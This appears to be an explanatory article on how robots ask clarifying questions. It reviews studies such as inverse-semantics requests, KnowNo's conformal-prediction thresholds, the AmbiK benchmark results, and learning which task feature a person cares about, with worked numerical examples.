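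S2 takes a lot of computation because the robot has to interpret every sentence it considers. The team therefore used S1 to make a shortlist and S2 to choose from it. Since S1 favours short sentences, it could leave a long but clear one off the shortlist.

To compare the methods, the team showed online participants a picture of a scene with a request from the robot and asked them which of five videos showed the right response. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

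| Request | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Templates | 47% |
| G3 without a listener model (S1) | 52.3% |
| G3 with a listener model (S2) | 64.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

The difference between templates and S1 was not statistically significant, while S2 was clearly better. So most of the improvement came from modelling the listener. The templates were also a weak baseline because they identified parts by number, as in "Please hand me part 2", which means nothing to someone who has never seen the numbering.

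S2 beat the templates by 17 points but fell about 30 points short of the researchers' own wording. Many people confused "the white leg that is near the black table" with the one *under* it, and the robot's grammar didn't include "next to", which would have been clearer. S2 can only predict a misunderstanding if G3 would make the same mistake. If people interpret "near" differently from the model, the robot will choose an ambiguous sentence that the model rates as clear.

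The team then ran a study with 16 people and real robots. While working on a separate assembly task, eight people heard only "Please help me" and eight heard requests chosen by S2. With S2, the share of interventions without errors rose from 57.1% to 77.6%, a statistically significant difference. The share that succeeded within the 60-second limit rose from 70.3% to 80%, which was not significant. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* offers a plausible reason: people who didn't understand a request could keep trying things until something worked. A vague request may therefore still get the robot its table leg, but take more of the person's time. The time people took on requests other than handing over parts fell from 33.3 to 25.1 seconds with S2, though that difference was not significant either.

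The experimenters had to step in 19 times to prevent possible damage and 15 times to get the software out of an infinite loop, so the system wasn't yet ready to work unattended. Some participants responded to the robots' requests with clarifying questions, which the robots couldn't answer.

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues later extended the object-fetching POMDP in *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) so that the robot could choose how to ask, taking into account both how long a question takes and how clear it is. The robot could point at an item, look at it, or highlight it with a virtual sphere in the person's headset. Looking is quicker than pointing but harder to interpret, so the model includes the probability that the person thinks the robot is looking at a neighbouring item. The robot therefore tends to look at items that stand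 apart and point at ones that are close together.

Rosen and colleagues divided 80 participants into three groups. The robot chose correctly 72% of the time when it couldn't ask questions, 82% when it could ask by looking or pointing, and 93% when it could ask by highlighting. Highlighting was also the fastest, averaging 5.07 seconds, compared with 7.59 without questions and 8.10 with looking and pointing. Every group wore the headset because it also tracked their eyes, so these times don't reflect the effort of putting one on.

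## What can a clarifying question miss about what a person wants?

In Whitney and colleagues' fetching trials, the person always wanted one of the six items on the table, and the robot only had to hand it over. In other settings, a robot can ask a sensible question, get an answer and still do the wrong thing. A clarifying question works only if the robot is considering the right meaning, its probabilities for the possible meanings are reliable, the person gives a true and useful answer, and knowing which object they mean is enough to do what they want.

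### The right answer has to be on the list

If a robotic forklift hasn't detected the metal crate a person wants, it may ask them to choose between two wooden ones, and the person may pick the closer match.

In an experiment by Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, a person asked a robot arm for a box of digestive tablets that was out of view of the camera near its gripper. Two versions of the robot couldn't move the camera before choosing. One asked whether the person meant "the black object that is a white medicine box", and the person said yes. The other offered a choice of two visible objects, and the person chose one. Both versions picked the wrong box.

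In Liu and Yang's own system, a vision-language model decides whether to move the camera, ask a question or select an object. In the same scene, it told the person that it couldn't see the tablets. They repeated the name, and the robot kept looking until it found the box. The table shows how many scenes each approach got right, with one trial per scene:

| Approach | Object in view but a detail unclear (5 scenes) | Several medicines to choose from (2 scenes) | Object out of view (2 scenes) |
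|---|---|---|---|
| Pick without asking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask with a fixed camera (both versions) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Move the camera and ask if necessary | 5 | 2 | 2 |

When the object was already in view, asking one question worked as well as looking again. Looking again spared the person the question, but in one scene it took 16 new views. It did better than asking only when the object was out of sight. Nine scenes are enough to show that looking again can solve this problem, but too few to show how reliably.

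The person can also help the robot find a missing candidate. A post by Tellex's lab, the Humans To Robots Laboratory, describes a tourist who asks for an ice cream truck and learns that it is behind the ticket booth. For the missing crate, the robot would do better to ask "Where is it?" than to ask about the crates in view. Tellex is still working on such searches. The lab's *Publications* page lists a 2026 paper she wrote with Ivy He and Jason Xinyu Liu on using language and gesture to guide a search for objects.

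Looking around doesn't help if the robot lacks a concept rather than an object. Andreea Bobu and colleagues studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). People guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee, and the robot tried to explain their movements using three features of the task. Some people steered the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the three features described. So the robot also estimated whether any of its explanations fit well. Metric 2 discards that information when it normalises the scores. A poor fit can be a sign that something is missing, but the robot still has to find out what.

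Some commands don't give the robot a natural list of candidates. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) use the example "Move closer to the table" in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*. If there are several tables, the command is ambiguous, and the robot can ask which one. The command is also vague, because "closer" doesn't specify an exact distance, and identifying the table doesn't settle how close the robot should get.

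### Can the robot trust its own probabilities?

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system meant to stop overconfident robots from acting when they should ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. KnowNo decides which options to keep using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from test cases. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

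Here is an invented example with nine test commands, where the designers want to keep the correct step at least 80% of the time. The model's scores for the correct steps, from highest to lowest, are:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

With N test commands and an allowed error rate of ε, the threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.30.

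Suppose someone says "Place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both pass the threshold and the robot asks. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead.

The 80% comes from ranking the scores. If the new command comes from the same source as the nine test commands, the score of its correct step is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a combined ranking. The score passes the threshold in eight of those places.

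The guarantee therefore requires the test cases and new commands to be independent samples from the same distribution. A robot calibrated on kitchen commands has no guarantee in a workshop. In a plan with several steps, each action affects what the robot faces next, so Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score that any correct step received in each.

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, because bad scores lower the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. But the guarantee is an average over commands. If three-quarters of commands are easy and the robot always keeps the right step for them, it can reach 80% overall while keeping the right step for only a fifth of the hard ones.

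Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) then tested it on harder commands from *AmbiK*, their set of 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. Each pair has a clear command and an ambiguous version. For example, one command specifies a ceramic mug and the other just "a mug", in a kitchen that also has a glass one.

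The robot should ask about the mug because the choice depends on the person's preference, as it does in 42% of the pairs. In the others, it should usually be able to work out the answer from common sense (42.5%) or safety (15.5%), such as which plate can go in a microwave. Ivanova and colleagues don't want a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

They also tested two related methods. LAP adjusts the scores according to whether an action seems possible and safe, while LofreeCP estimates uncertainty from repeated answers instead of the model's internal probabilities. All three methods had a target success rate of 80%. The table shows how often the robot asked for help:

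| Method and model | Clear commands | Preference | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LAP, Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
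| LofreeCP, Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% |

LAP never asked with the other three models. KnowNo with Llama-2-7B asked about more than half of the commands in every category, including the clear ones. No method had a much higher number under "Preference" than under "Clear commands", as a good method would.

KnowNo with GPT-4 never asked a question, even though the options it kept contained only 9% of the keywords that identified the intended action in clear commands and 2% in preference commands. Both figures are far below 80%, though keyword matching is a different measure from Ren and colleagues' success rate. Ivanova and colleagues think the GPT models scored their top option so far above the rest that usually only one option remained.

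When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its own commands, they got results close to the original ones. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded on 79% of 300 tasks and asked for help on 85%. They counted only 170 of the tasks as ambiguous, so at least a third of KnowNo's questions were about clear commands.

These models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how a current model would do. But with any model, a calibrated threshold can control how often the robot keeps the right option, but can't make the scores separate commands that need a question from those that don't.

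### Getting a true and useful answer

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person chooses correctly. Suppose the robot asks about every command and the right option is on its list 80% of the time. If people choose that option 90% of the time when it is listed, the robot succeeds on 72% of commands. The 2017 fetching robot also relied on truthful answers.

Another approach is to make questions easier to answer. Terashima and colleagues based their system's questions on a survey. People looked at a picture of an object, closed it, and ranked the object's visual attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Printed text came first for books, with an average rank of 1.59, and color came first for cups, at 1.45. Size came last in all six object categories.

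In the main test, which used 120 scenes, each participant answered one question from each of the three methods and ranked the questions from easiest to hardest to answer. Their system's questions had an average rank of 1.36, compared with 1.97 when the vision-language model chose the attribute and 2.67 when it wrote its question freely. But the freely written questions led to the right object more often than the model's single-attribute questions did, so being easy to answer isn't enough to make a question useful.

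The participants could see the photograph as they answered, but someone calling to a robot from another room would have to rely on memory. The researchers also scored each reply against a fixed target, so the test didn't include people who hadn't made up their minds. They left multi-turn dialog and recovery from wrong answers for future work.

A robot can also fail to use a helpful answer. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, a robot with a fixed camera asked whether the person meant the object with a colorful pattern. The person replied with the name of the medicine they wanted, but the robot repeated its question.

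### From the object to the purpose

In "Put the pallet on the truck", "the pallet" refers to an object, but the person also wants the job done in a certain way, such as with the pallet in a particular spot on the truck or handled with a certain amount of care. The person might be giving the command because a customer needs the goods today. In that case, if the truck has a flat tire, another truck would serve the purpose better than the one named. The 2013 questions were only about objects, which is one reason the robot got many more objects right than actions.

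People are usually right to leave most of this out. In another post, the Humans To Robots Laboratory points out that when we give directions, we mention street corners and traffic signals but not which gait to use.

When asked which object they want, people sometimes say only what they want it for. When Liu and Yang's robot asked which of three medicines someone wanted, the person said they wanted one for stomach and intestinal problems. The choices were allergy tablets, probiotic tablets and digestive tablets, so at least two could have fit. Liu and Yang counted the robot's choice as correct because they used the person's reply to define the target. But a robot that knows the purpose may still need to ask which object the person wants.

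Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied preferences about how a robot should do a task. Their robot learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table by watching people demonstrate. It tries to recover a reward function, a formula that scores each movement by adding up features such as the cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop, each multiplied by a weight:

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

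People can't attend to everything at once, so the robot models a demonstration's probability as proportional to exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …), where φ is the value of a feature, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how much attention they paid to it. β and θ affect this probability only through their product, so a person who cares a lot about the laptop but paid it no attention looks the same to the robot as one who doesn't care about it.

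A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then finds the doubtful features by checking how much each remaining one varies between demonstrations. If people always keep the cup upright but carry it past the laptop at varying distances, they probably weren't thinking about the laptop. The robot then says "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. A question about the words "the cup" could never bring up the laptop, because the command doesn't mention it.

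Merker and colleagues tested the request with 12 people and a real robot arm. Naming the uncertain feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where the full range of possible rewards is 1. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people its current movement.

The gain depended on the robot learning from the new demonstrations with extra weight on the feature it had named. Without the extra weight, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied it in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly. Much of the request's value therefore came from the robot knowing which feature the demonstrations were about. People also responded to the request by concentrating on the named feature and relaxing about the others. However, they didn't find the task significantly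 less work, and only five of the 12 preferred this version.

In this study, the robot always named the correct feature and people had heard all four goals of the task beforehand, so the results don't show whether a robot can raise a concern that the person hasn't thought of. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reduces the person's work by having them choose between two movements that differ only in the uncertain feature, such as distance from a human. This choice is as simple as answering the forklift's yes-or-no questions, but it tells the robot how to act rather than which object to use.

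Conversation can reveal goals that aren't on a fixed list of features. In 2024 Rachel Ma, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues described a method for this in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. Their system writes possible goals in ordinary language and has a language model play a person with each goal. It then updates the probability of each goal based on how likely the simulated person would be to say what the real person said.

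For example, suppose a shopping assistant assigns equal probability to a vegetarian dinner and a dinner with meat. The person then mentions that one of their guests is bringing a lentil dish. If the assistant's model gives that remark a probability of 0.08 when the person wants a vegetarian dinner and 0.02 when they want one with meat, the probability of the vegetarian dinner rises to 80%. The remark changes what the assistant should put in the basket, even though it doesn't answer a question about a noun phrase or name anything to buy.

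The approach still requires the right goal to be among the candidates and the language model's probabilities to be reasonable. If the person is planning around a guest's nut allergy and none of the candidates accounts for it, the system will assign increasing probability to the wrong kind of dinner.

### Tellex's recent public statements

Ren and colleagues call their aim "uncertainty alignment", and Merker and colleagues write about "misaligned" rewards. Both groups are describing their own work, and the terms are not Tellex's.

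Tellex and David Watkins wrote the chapter "Elephants Don't Write Sonnets" for the book *Designing an Intelligence* (2026) and now have a blog, *What to Tell the Robot*. The announcement on the Humans To Robots Laboratory's *Substack* page describes robotics as "the grand challenge of AI" and invites a broader audience to discuss technology, safety and what a truly intelligent robot would require. An earlier post from the lab about safety covers the security risk that someone who gains unauthorized access to a robot could obtain private information about its surroundings or cause physical harm.

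The lab explains its view of questions most clearly in a post on mixed reality. It attributes communication failures to a mismatch between two agents' mental states, and describes asking questions as a way for a robot to get information that "targets its uncertainty" and recover from failure.

Tellex and Watkins (2026) discuss using AI for writing and research in *The First Hit Is Free*, a blog post from May. Tellex describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to update an old program for a robot dog. Claude kept suggesting changes to the source files, but she knew the problem was in a different file and had to redirect it several times. She concludes that human guidance is still critical, and she and Watkins take full responsibility for anything they publish with AI's help.
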